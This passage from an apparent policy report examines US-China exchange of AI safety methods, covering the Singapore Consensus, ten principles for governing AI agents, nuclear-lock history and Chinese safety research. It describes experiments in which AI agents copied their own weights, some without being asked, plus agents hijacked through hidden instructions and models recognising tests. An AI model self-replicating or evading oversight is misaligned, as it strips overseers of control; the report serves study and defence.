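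The Chinese side also had a larger role in the writing in 2026. The five writing coordinators in 2025 came from MIT, Bengio's institute in Montreal and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that organises the exchange. In 2026, one of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, worked for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The secretariat had four people from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute, a Western non-profit. Because people from both sides helped draft the text, it is less likely to read as a Western document that Chinese scientists merely approved.

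### Singapore as host

Singapore takes no side in the contest between Washington and Beijing. A Chinese company can probably accept an invitation from Singapore's government more easily than one from an American laboratory, just as an American company can probably accept it more easily than one from a Chinese laboratory. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told the second exchange that hosting was an honour and that "we do not take this privilege lightly" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*).

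The host has its own interests, though. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials present the Consensus as a common language that Southeast Asian countries could use to coordinate research and regulation. Singapore chairs the region's working group on AI governance and has organised a contest to test models in regional languages, with participants from China, India, Japan and South Korea as well as Southeast Asia. Singapore has influence over the Consensus's content as well as the guest list, because IMDA staff help write it and the companion report cites IMDA's guidance on AI agents as an authority under six of its ten principles.

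### What changed in 2026

The second exchange, on 18 and 19 May 2026, lasted two days instead of one. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* explains that AI had changed a great deal in a year, partly because new training methods had made models more capable. The writers updated the 2025 text and put it through the same process of comment and revision.

The updated Singapore Consensus makes societal resilience a fourth area. It covers preparing for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop, for example by fixing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and reporting incidents. The 2025 version gave it a single paragraph at the end of the chapter on control. It became a separate area because prevention was failing to stop some harm. New models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and developers were releasing models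 with advanced biological knowledge behind safeguards that attackers could consistently bypass.

Open-weight models received their own section for similar reasons. In 2025 the Singapore Consensus described mixed findings on whether harmful training data made a model less safe. By 2026 it described careful selection of training data as one of the best available defences, citing an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They removed text about biological hazards before training a model, which then resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models given safeguards after the main training. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge remained weak and failed after several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The Consensus also calls for developers to try retraining their own open-weight models for harm before release, which few do.

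An updated agenda can therefore help a method spread, even though it does not contain the method. A Chinese or American engineer who reads it learns that experts rate filtering above unlearning and can look up the experiment. The paper describing the experiment was already public, but the agenda singles it out from hundreds of others, with the endorsement of scientists from both countries.

The 2025 edition called for research on preventing harmful distillation, which is training a model on the output of a competitor's model. American agencies later accused six Chinese firms of doing this. The 2026 edition does not include the topic among its development problems and does not explain the omission. The reason may have been space, but the subject would have been awkward at a meeting that now included Chinese companies.

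### Ten principles for managing AI agents

The companion report concerns agents, which can change files, spend money or send messages without asking anyone first. It sets out ten principles.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what authority |
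| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Validated deployment | The agent passes tests suited to its autonomy before release |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks, including instructions hidden in what it reads |
| Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread among agents that work together |
| Runtime assurance | Someone checks that the agent still behaves as it did when approved |
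| Interruptibility | People can stop the agent and reverse its actions, and it cannot prevent them |
| Legibility | People can understand why the agent acted |
| Human oversight | People make the decisions at set points, especially before irreversible steps |

The Singapore Consensus draws on research papers and company documents for what developers do, and on laws, standards and official guidance for what governments expect. It treats a practice that several companies or countries arrived at independently as a sign of convergence. On interruptibility, for example, it compares the EU's requirement for a "stop" button with Chinese guidance that calls for "one-click control". Such comparisons show officials where rival countries could recognise each other's rules without negotiating new ones.

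### Working through one principle

Least privilege is an example of how much procedure the companion report gives. If a company wants an agent to fix a fault in its billing software, the report's guidance divides the work among three parties.

1. The agent's developer ties its permissions to this task, so that they do not carry over to the next one, and decides which actions are never allowed. The developer also builds in a check before each use of a tool and a limit on how often the agent can use tools, so that any attempt to gain more access comes to light.
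2. The company that deploys the agent adapts these limits to its own systems. It decides when the agent must ask for fresh authorisation, and it does not give the agent free run of the machine.
3. The cloud provider supplies an isolated environment with restricted access to files and to the network.

The agent could then edit the billing code but could not open customer records or send data outside the company. If it needed the payments database, it would have to ask.

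The report then describes what companies do. Anthropic restricts access to both files and the network, because a hijacked agent could use either one, if left open, to get around the restriction on the other. OpenAI's coding agent has no network access by default and can edit only the folder it is working in. DeepSeek has built a platform that runs many isolated environments at once and adjusts the isolation to the job. Huawei's cloud division warns about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. OpenClaw runs with its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes it over also controls the computer. The division recommends isolating the network and tells users not "to grant permissions with a single click to save time". China's industry ministry advises against giving such agents administrator rights.

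A security engineer could turn this entry into a checklist in an afternoon, but it contains no code, settings, numerical limit on tool use or test to confirm that the isolation works. Some of these are in the company documents that the report cites, so the entry is best described as a protocol with references to methods. A competent team would also learn little from it, since least privilege has been a standard rule of computer security for decades.

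The guidance is less detailed on newer problems. For multi-agent stability, it recommends that developers work out how errors might spread and design controls for the whole system, but it identifies no established way of doing so. It acknowledges that the principles inherited from security engineering are more mature. None of the ten principles covers agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, which is close to the danger that most worried the IDAIS scientists in Shanghai.

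In one of the cases, China's Alibaba and two American companies, Cisco and Okta, jointly wrote a technical framework for authorising what agents do, including when one agent passes a task to another. This is collaboration in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, and it concerns a method. But the second Singapore exchange cannot have produced the framework, because the companies drafted it in 2025 for an internet standards body.

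### Can a list of priorities change what people work on?

The main limit of the Consensus, as of any research agenda, is that it tells researchers what to study but not how. To stop models from recognising tests, for example, the 2026 edition suggests removing the clues that give a test away and watching for suspicious behaviour, but a laboratory would have to invent most of the technique. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody has solved these problems yet.

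The contributors write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act. In such cases, exchanging more techniques would have made little difference.

Defenders of the Consensus can reply that a shared list directs money and talent. The contributors hope it will "inform research funding", and the IMDA officials call it a "globally aligned research roadmap". IMDA argues that countries need to cooperate to make the best use of limited resources. A non-expert funder in Beijing or Washington could use the list to choose projects, and a scientist could cite it to show that a proposal matters beyond one country. Each side could then fund work that the other also needs without meeting again. To help with this, the 2026 Consensus sorts its priorities under seven policy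 areas, from cyberattack to child safety.

Evidence that this has happened is harder to find. The 2026 edition would be a natural place to report it, but its summary, introduction and conclusion name no grant or programme that followed from the 2025 list. They repeat that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces work on safety. The list may still have had an effect, since a funder can use it without telling the writers. A rise in spending on the listed topics would be weak evidence of this, because the committee took many of them from the plans of companies and agencies already working on them. A call for proposals that cited the Consensus would be better evidence, as would a funder's move into a topic it had neglected.

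The list's breadth also makes it less useful for deciding what to fund. It covers most of technical AI safety, and the contributors acknowledge in their 2026 conclusion that they do not all agree on how to rank the items. A funder could use it to justify almost any safety project, including ones already under way.

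## What does nuclear history show about passing safety methods to a rival?

A research agenda leaves each side to work out its own techniques, but American nuclear scientists have at times tried to give a rival the techniques themselves. They passed a simple idea to the Soviet Union with little trouble, and over many years they taught Chinese specialists how to guard and account for nuclear material. China also asked for help with the locks on its weapons, but the US government refused. In 1999, accusations of espionage ended most contact between American and Chinese weapons laboratories.

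### Why some safety devices are easier to give away

The United States helped some nuclear rivals with safety devices and refused others, even though a nuclear state is safer if its rival's weapons cannot go off by accident or on the orders of a rogue officer. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tries to explain this uneven record in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

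Ding's explanation begins with the simplicity of early permissive action links (PALs), which were little more than combination locks on electrical switches. A weapon could not arm until someone entered the right code. Engineers who knew that such a lock existed could design their own, so a country could share the idea while revealing almost nothing about its warheads.

Later devices are harder to share because designers build them into the warhead. To copy one, engineers need to know how it interacts with the weapon's electronics and explosives, and much of that is tacit knowledge. Teaching it may reveal how the teacher's own warheads work. The recipient may have to describe its own weapons in return, and it may suspect that a foreign device hides a way to disable them.

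Ding argues that engineers can manage these risks if they have met their counterparts repeatedly. Through those meetings, they learn what the other side needs, which subjects are off limits and whom they can trust. They can then plan an exchange that avoids warhead secrets and vouch for it to their own governments. So a state should be willing to share a simple device even without such contact, but a complex one only if the contact exists.

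| | Little contact between engineers | Repeated contact between engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple device | Shared: Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Theory predicts sharing; none of the four cases |
| Complex device | Withheld: China, 1990–99; Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Shared: Russia, 1994–2007 |

### The Soviet Union, Russia and Pakistan

Between 1961 and 1963, the United States told the Soviet Union about early permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. Some of this information went through a 1963 meeting of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both blocs had discussed nuclear dangers in private since 1957. The United States was still installing the locks at the time. President Kennedy decided in June 1962 to buy them for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces, according to the White House's *Permissive Links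 for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

A Track II meeting was enough because the message was short. One side could tell the other, without handing over hardware or drawings, that such a lock existed, that it used one itself, and that both would be safer if the other side did too.

The exchange with Russia was much more demanding. Under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement of December 1994, engineers from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on complex safety technology until 2007. They already knew each other. In 1988 each side had measured a nuclear test at the other's site, and in 1992 Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Russia's two weapons design institutes. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that joint work on basic science opened the way to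 more sensitive subjects.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and American engineers had almost no prior relationship with the people who built them. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its arsenal with more basic measures but withheld advanced PALs. American officials worried about breaking the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and Pakistani officers worried that an American lock might let Washington disable their weapons.

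### What China learned from the American laboratories

The Chinese case is the closest to today's AI dialogues because it involves the same two countries. It is also the best documented, because Hecker took part in it for three decades. He championed the exchanges and still thinks they were right, so the dates he gives are likely to be more reliable than his judgement of the benefits.

Twelve Chinese scientists visited Los Alamos in July 1978, six months before the United States and China established full diplomatic relations. The early visits dealt with basic physics and energy, and the hosts kept their guests away from classified work. In 1981 Fang Yi, the vice premier in charge of science, asked Louis Rosen, the head of a large particle accelerator at Los Alamos, how China could catch up with the West. Rosen told him to send hundreds of young scientists abroad every year, each for at least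 a year, because a month would not be enough to learn how good research is done. Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some, and Rosen persuaded Washington to agree.

From 1984, American laboratories taught Chinese specialists about safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether nuclear material has gone missing. Americans lectured in China, and Chinese specialists took courses in the United States. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven, another government laboratory. Hecker credits this small group with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system. They also set up accounting programmes, first at the country's two nuclear power plants.

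Transferring this method took the kind of contact that Ding's theory would suggest. The specialists learned safeguards by spending months with people who did the work every day, rather than from a statement or a two-day meeting. They then went home and trained others.

When Hecker first visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre in Beijing, in March 1994, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week there showing officials how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, call this the first substantive joint project of the "lab-to-lab" programme, which the two countries' weapons laboratories had started in 1995.

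How far these practices spread from civilian to military sites is less certain. Hecker writes that the Americans are "not sure" how much the defence complex adopted, because they lost touch with it after 1999. Elsewhere he concludes that the cooperation greatly improved protection at all Chinese nuclear sites, and that the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. That is plausible, but no American could check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency was also training China's specialists, so even the civilian improvements cannot be credited to the laboratories alone.

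### The locks that China asked for

Meanwhile, contacts were also developing with the Chinese weapons programme. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai whose ties to the programme were little known, arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to visit the Lop Nur test site in 1982. Agnew went as a private citizen and was the site's first Western visitor. He walked through the test tunnels and took home rock samples, which Los Alamos analysed.

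His hosts asked for help with PALs, and Agnew took the request to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, turned it down, saying the NPT did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

The legal reason looks weaker for China than for Pakistan. The treaty forbids helping non-nuclear-weapon states to make nuclear weapons, and it counts any country that tested one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China had done so in 1964. The treaty also bans giving anyone control over a nuclear weapon, but a lock whose codes only the Chinese held would have given them control only over their own weapons.

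China needed help with weapon safety. Hecker and his colleagues concluded in a May 1994 paper for the Department of Energy that China kept its weapons safe mainly by handling them carefully. The designs apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear blast if the explosive inside a weapon accidentally goes off at a single point. They also seemed to lack explosives that resist fire and shock. The Chinese had hinted that they would like to work together on weapon safety and security.

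Hecker wanted a broad programme that would begin with basic science, to build trust, and also cover weapon safety. In October 1994 he took four colleagues to Mianyang, in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The hosts were candid and proposed eight areas for joint work, from lasers to safeguards, but they did not mention that China was testing a nuclear device that week. Hecker learned later that the test had helped China develop warheads small enough to put several on one missile.

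The State Department confined the programme to non-proliferation and safeguards, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. They worried about Chinese spying and about China's possible links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The Energy Department then brought in more of its laboratories, and China brought in its civilian institutes. Hecker writes that Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists as a result. The Americans hoped that success with safeguards would let them return to weapon safety later, but they never got the chance.

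The refusal may not have kept China from getting the locks. Hecker's 1994 paper suggested that China might already have had help with PALs from Russia, whose weapons institutes had begun working with China's in 1992. According to Hecker, that cooperation has continued since then and has dealt mostly with the science behind weapons, and much less with safety or security. If he is right, Russia was less interested in making China's arsenal safe than the Americans had been.

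### The Cox report and what survived it

A committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, reported on 25 May 1999 that China had stolen classified information on seven US warheads, including the most advanced, the W88. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*, the committee described the national laboratories as a relatively open environment that China had targeted for decades, and judged that the penetration "almost certainly continues today". Brandt and Hecker write that the committee accused China of using the lab-to-lab programme itself to gather intelligence.

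American intelligence agencies confirmed in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report to Congress last updated in 2006. Scientific travel also led to at least one leak. Peter Lee, an American physicist, admitted that on a trip to China in 1985 he told Chinese nuclear scientists about classified work on using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. His lawyer said he wanted to help them and raise his own standing.

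But the suspected leak of the W88 design occurred between 1984 and 1988, at least seven years before the lab-to-lab programme began. The best-known suspect, Wen Ho Lee of Los Alamos, faced 59 charges of mishandling information but was not charged with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one charge, and the judge apologised to him. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage and advised the government to weigh the benefits of laboratory contacts, including their value for safety, before ending them. Hecker writes that the government ignored this advice.

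American officials discouraged further contact, and China broke off relations with the laboratories. When Hecker tried to restart the programme in 2004, Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, supported him. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials were willing to write that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial, and the two sides never resumed the programme. The accusations had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists, whose relatives now believed the scientists' achievements were stolen.

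The two sides also wanted different things. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 staff worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The academy was much more interested in basic science, which the Americans had more reason to guard.

Civilian cooperation did better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. Hecker recalls that his Chinese colleagues at first dismissed nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and that it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. In this case, the methods were useful only after the Chinese specialists came to share the American concern.

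Private talks outlasted the official ones. Chinese weapons scientists kept meeting American academics after 1999, and from 2014 they joined workshops that Hecker helped run at Stanford University's centre in Beijing. The organisers avoided transferring technology and worked instead on defining threats and deciding what a security system must do, because China could by then build whatever equipment it needed. Brandt and Hecker report that the pandemic halted the workshops in early 2020.

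A nuclear security training centre that China and the United States had planned together opened near Beijing in 2016. Rivalry has since derailed official engagement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit. NTI co-hosted a private Track II meeting there in July 2026, which it describes as a way to keep experts talking. So China has kept the building and the training, but the government contact that produced them has lapsed.

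### How well does the theory hold up?

Ding's theory fits all four cases, but with so few, one doubtful classification would matter a great deal. Ding classifies China as a case of little contact, although its scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978 and leaders of the US and Chinese weapons programmes had visited each other by 1994. Ding could fairly answer that most of this contact concerned basic physics and safeguards, and that weapons engineers met only a few times. But someone must still judge how much contact is enough, and that is easier to do once the outcome is known.

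Politics could explain the same results. Russia in 1994 was weak and friendly, and Washington feared that its nuclear material would be stolen. China was suspected of spying and proliferation, and Pakistan had just defied American policy by testing nuclear weapons. These facts could have predicted which country would get help, without any knowledge of the engineers.

Politics also affects how much contact engineers have with each other. John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, had to put off a visit to Lop Nur in 1989 because China had crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. Later the State Department narrowed the exchanges, and the Cox report ended them. The lack of trust between engineers may therefore have resulted partly from bad relations between their governments.

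Still, the scientists did influence their governments. The State Department approved the lab-to-lab programme in July 1994, after more than a decade of visits and shortly after Hecker had presented his case in Washington. Without those visits and a proposal from the scientists, officials would probably have had no programme to approve. The evidence fits a more modest version of Ding's theory, in which contact between scientists makes it possible to share a complex method, but governments decide whether to share it.

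Agnew's failed errand in 1982 is an awkward case for the theory, and it falls before the period that Ding examines. Hecker's account does not make clear whether the Chinese wanted a basic lock, like those of the early 1960s, or a modern one. The theory predicts that Washington would have shared a basic lock but refused a modern one, although officials gave a legal reason for refusing, not the risk to warhead secrets. The NPT came into force in 1970, after the disclosures to Moscow, so it could not have prevented them.

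It is also hard to know what the Soviet Union did with the American idea. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, thought Soviet safeguards were far stricter than those of the United States or any other country. The Soviets could have adopted the idea and improved on it, but leaders who distrusted their own officers could equally have built strict controls without any hint from Washington. Ding's theory is compatible with both explanations, because it only explains why the United States shared the idea. But citing PALs as proof that sharing made the world safer would also require evidence that the Soviets adopted the idea.

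Hecker argues, as a compliment to China, that its scientists cared less about particular American secrets than about how Americans ran laboratories, trained young researchers and tied experiments to computer models. The weapons academy later rebuilt itself along American lines, drawing on published descriptions of the American system, scientists who had trained in the West and probably what its own visitors had seen. This poses a further difficulty for sharing safety methods, because this knowledge is also tacit and it strengthened a rival's weapons programme. Long stays are a good way to teach safety practice, but a visitor who stays for a year also learns much about how the host laboratory works.

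The Americans also learned from the exchanges. Three of the five visitors who reached Lop Nur in 1990 worked in intelligence analysis, and the Chinese knew it. One of them, Danny Stillman, went to China nine times during the 1990s and wrote a 506-page manuscript about its weapons programme, but the CIA blocked parts of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The exchanges were the United States' best source of information about China's secretive arsenal, and it lost that source in 1999.

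### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it fails

With both nuclear weapons and AI, countries have a reason to share safety methods because a rival's accident can harm them, but they worry that sharing could help the rival advance. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL precedent to argue that the United States may want to make its competitors' AI safer. It warns that this must not also improve their AI capabilities, and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

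RAND also argues that later cooperation may depend on contact between experts now. The two recommendations are in tension. In Hecker's experience, scientists came to trust each other by doing science together, and a programme that officials restricted to safe subjects lost the people it most needed. Experts who discuss only reporting formats may get to know each other well enough to agree on a format, but not well enough to work on anything harder.

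Most of the exchanges ended because of the Cox report's accusations about secrets that had probably leaked before the lab-to-lab programme existed. American agencies' charge in September 2026 that Chinese firms had trained models on the output of American ones could do similar damage to exchanges on AI safety, even for researchers who had nothing to do with it. Private meetings might survive, as they did in the nuclear case when official ones stopped.

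The comparison fails first over secrecy. PALs belonged to the state, and American officials had to decide whether to reveal them. Most AI safety methods are published as papers and code, which a researcher in Beijing can download without permission. Ding's question of whether a government will agree to share hardly applies to these published methods.

An early PAL also made a bomb harder to misuse without making it more destructive. AI developers often cannot separate safety from capability this clearly, as with RLHF. Even a simple AI safety method can therefore raise the worry about capability that Ding associates with complex devices.

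In 1962 the Americans had a working lock for nuclear weapons, and they could describe it. Nobody has an equivalent for keeping advanced AI under control, as the IDAIS scientists acknowledged in Venice. Much of what rivals could share is unfinished research that either side might finish. China had much more to learn than the United States from their nuclear exchanges, because it had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Chinese and American AI researchers are much closer to equal, so an exchange could benefit both sides more evenly, but each side would also have more to lose if the other learned too much.

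Readers of a published paper may still lack tacit knowledge, the computing power to repeat a large experiment, or access to the strongest models. The old pattern of long visits and official permission may still apply to computing power and model access. Rosen's accelerator hosted about 1,000 outside users a year, and by the late 1980s these included Chinese scientists, who had no such machine at home. An equivalent in AI would let researchers from a rival country spend months inside a leading company, running experiments on its best models. The IDAIS scientists came nearest to asking for this in Beijing in 2024, when they called for visiting-researcher programmes.

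## Have safety methods moved between US and Chinese researchers, and did the meetings move them?

Safety methods move between American and Chinese researchers, mostly through published papers and code. The dialogues have influenced which dangers some Chinese researchers write about and what they call those dangers. Workshops run by people from the dialogues also helped shape one set of guidelines for open-weight models. But in the cases traced below, no dialogue demonstrably passed on a technique that was not already public.

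### How much the two sides work together

The most relevant figures, from Bucknall and colleagues, cover the foreign co-authors of AI safety papers by researchers at American institutions. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of these co-authors and has stayed ahead since, although most of the American papers had no foreign co-author. A paper with both Chinese and British co-authors counts once for each country, so the national figures overlap.

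Bucknall and colleagues' data show that Chinese and American safety researchers were writing papers together years before the dialogues began. The team left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the series ends before the first IDAIS session and cannot show whether the dialogues led to more joint work.

Researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 papers together across all areas of AI in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to figures from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). The Observatory also found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021, while US-Chinese research collaboration overall fell.

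More recent figures come from NeurIPS, the field's leading annual conference. According to WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, 134 of the conference's 4,497 papers in 2024 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, as did 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. WIRED's reporter used an AI model to search the author lists for institutions and checked as many results as possible by hand. Such a search would also count papers whose only link between the two countries is one author with posts in both.

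Other researchers describe the same period as one of separation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications and found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, followed by "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. ArcaMax, using data from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported that only a quarter of China's international collaborations across 74 fields of technology now involve Americans, down from more than half ten years earlier.

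These findings are compatible with WIRED's because China's output has grown. Its share of the world's papers in those 74 fields rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%, according to The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. A steady number of joint papers therefore makes up a shrinking share of the total. The number matters more than the share for spreading a safety method, since one good paper can be enough to spread it.

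Researchers can also adopt each other's work without co-writing papers. WIRED found that Meta's Llama models were central to 106 NeurIPS 2025 papers with Chinese authors, and that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 with American authors. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), a study of almost two million AI papers, found that China now challenges the United States and Europe in citations from abroad. These figures show that researchers on each side read and build on what the other publishes, but they are weak evidence of exchange on safety in particular, because they cover all of AI and the citations come from every foreign country.

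### Researchers who cross the Pacific

People carry tacit knowledge better than papers do, and many Chinese researchers have trained in the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. All had papers in a random sample from that year's NeurIPS. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

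Of the ten who returned to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior roles at technology giants and two founded companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Many American start-ups now use the Kimi models made by his company, Moonshot AI. Sheehan and Zhuang did not separate safety researchers from the rest, so their figures show how much know-how could have travelled this way but don't measure the spread of safety know-how.

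The researchers who stayed in the United States are also a channel. A NeurIPS spokesperson told WIRED that students and their advisers often keep collaborating long after the student leaves the university.

This channel may be narrowing. Chinese institutions employed 11% of sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28% in 2022, and Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more Chinese researchers are choosing to study and work at home. If fewer of them train in America, fewer will bring back American laboratory practice, and the exchange of methods would depend more on the dialogues.

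### Four questions about where a method came from

These figures show that channels are open, but not which methods passed through them. Crediting a meeting with a transfer requires knowing whether the meeting came before the work, whether the researchers name it as a source, whether the same people took part in both, and whether the method was already public. If it was public, the researchers could have read about it without attending a meeting, even if a meeting drew their attention to it.

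Three pieces of Chinese work have visible links to the dialogues: a set of self-replication tests, a scheme of red and yellow lines, and a framework for open-weight models.

### Fudan's tests of self-replication

In December 2024, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They connected each model to an agent scaffold, software that lets a model plan, run commands on a computer and read the results. They then gave each system access to its own code and weights and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten.

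The Beijing session of IDAIS had listed self-replication among its red lines nine months earlier, and the paper's title also uses the term "red line." But Pan and colleagues mention "international consensus statements" only in passing and cite no IDAIS text. They write that they mainly followed the methodology of OpenAI and Google, and they cite OpenAI's published reports on its o1 model and a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities by Mary Phuong and colleagues.

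The design of the experiment also suggests that the Fudan researchers did not start from the Beijing statement. The statement's red line covers systems that can copy themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, but the researchers instructed the systems to copy themselves. A team working from the statement would probably have tested first whether a system copies itself unasked. Pan and colleagues examined this in a later paper and reported some cases.

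Pan and Phuong are both listed as contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. By then the Fudan paper was 17 months old, so the exchange cannot have introduced the method. The Fudan work may instead have influenced the exchange, by helping to earn Pan an invitation. The Shanghai researchers almost certainly learned the method from work published by American and British laboratories. IDAIS may have helped to make "red line" a familiar term.

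In the follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models and judged the risk of self-replication minimal. Pan and colleagues noted that those tests were hard to reproduce because neither company had released enough detail about its scaffold.

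The Fudan researchers built their own scaffold and made it public. It has the model plan three steps ahead and list the information it still needs, which may help it finish long tasks. They also tested the whole replication process, while the companies had mostly tested separate parts of it, such as installing a model. Either difference could explain why the results disagree, and so could the choice of models, since the Fudan systems had their own weights to copy. A meeting could pass on details of the scaffold that the published papers did not.

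### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, credited IDAIS as the source of five red lines, which they listed in full in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, which would appear on a graph as a line at 45 degrees.

They also added "yellow lines", early warnings that a system is approaching a red line. They presented the idea as an extension of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company's published rules for strengthening safeguards as its models become more capable. The yellow lines also closely resemble the early-warning thresholds that the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Venice three months earlier. Both determine how rigorously a developer must test a model. The laboratory could have taken all these elements from public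 documents.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which turns the concept of red lines, which came from a dialogue, into a working procedure. A model that approaches a yellow line needs extra protection and oversight before work continues, and crossing a red line can stop its development or release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To measure how close a model is to a line, the framework prescribes tests that include WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two question sets that American researchers had already published openly.

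The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and Western models in seven areas of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory went beyond the scientists' list by testing persuasion, which is not one of the five IDAIS red lines. Liu, Yu and colleagues issued an updated version under the same title in February 2026.

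These results reached American readers without a meeting. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described the first report and noted that its findings resembled those of Western laboratories. A Tsinghua web page that lists the report, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), makes a stronger claim with less support. It describes the report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but names none.

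IDAIS almost certainly supplied the red lines, because Yang and colleagues say so. It is much less clear whether the scientists' conversations contributed anything beyond the published statement. The laboratory did not co-host an IDAIS session until July 2025, and its director, Zhou Bowen, joined Singapore's steering committee for the 2026 edition, both well after the paper. But without the Beijing meeting there would have been no statement to cite, so the meeting deserves credit for the idea even if nobody from the laboratory learned it there.

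### A framework for open-weight models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, is the strongest evidence that meetings shaped technical guidance. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI.

Many safety rules assume that a developer can check who its users are, block dangerous requests and withdraw a model that causes harm. None of this works once anyone can download the weights. Tse and colleagues identify the rules that fail and move most of the work to the period before release. A developer that followed their advice would:

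1. Filter hazardous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned.
2. Estimate in advance how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, a gap that tends to widen as models grow.
3. Attack the finished model before release, for example by retraining it for harm, to find out what a well-equipped attacker could get from it.
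4. Compare the result with what existing tools already allow, so as to isolate the added risk.
5. Release the weights fully if the remaining risk is low, in stages or to approved users if it is moderate, and not at all if the model crosses a red line.

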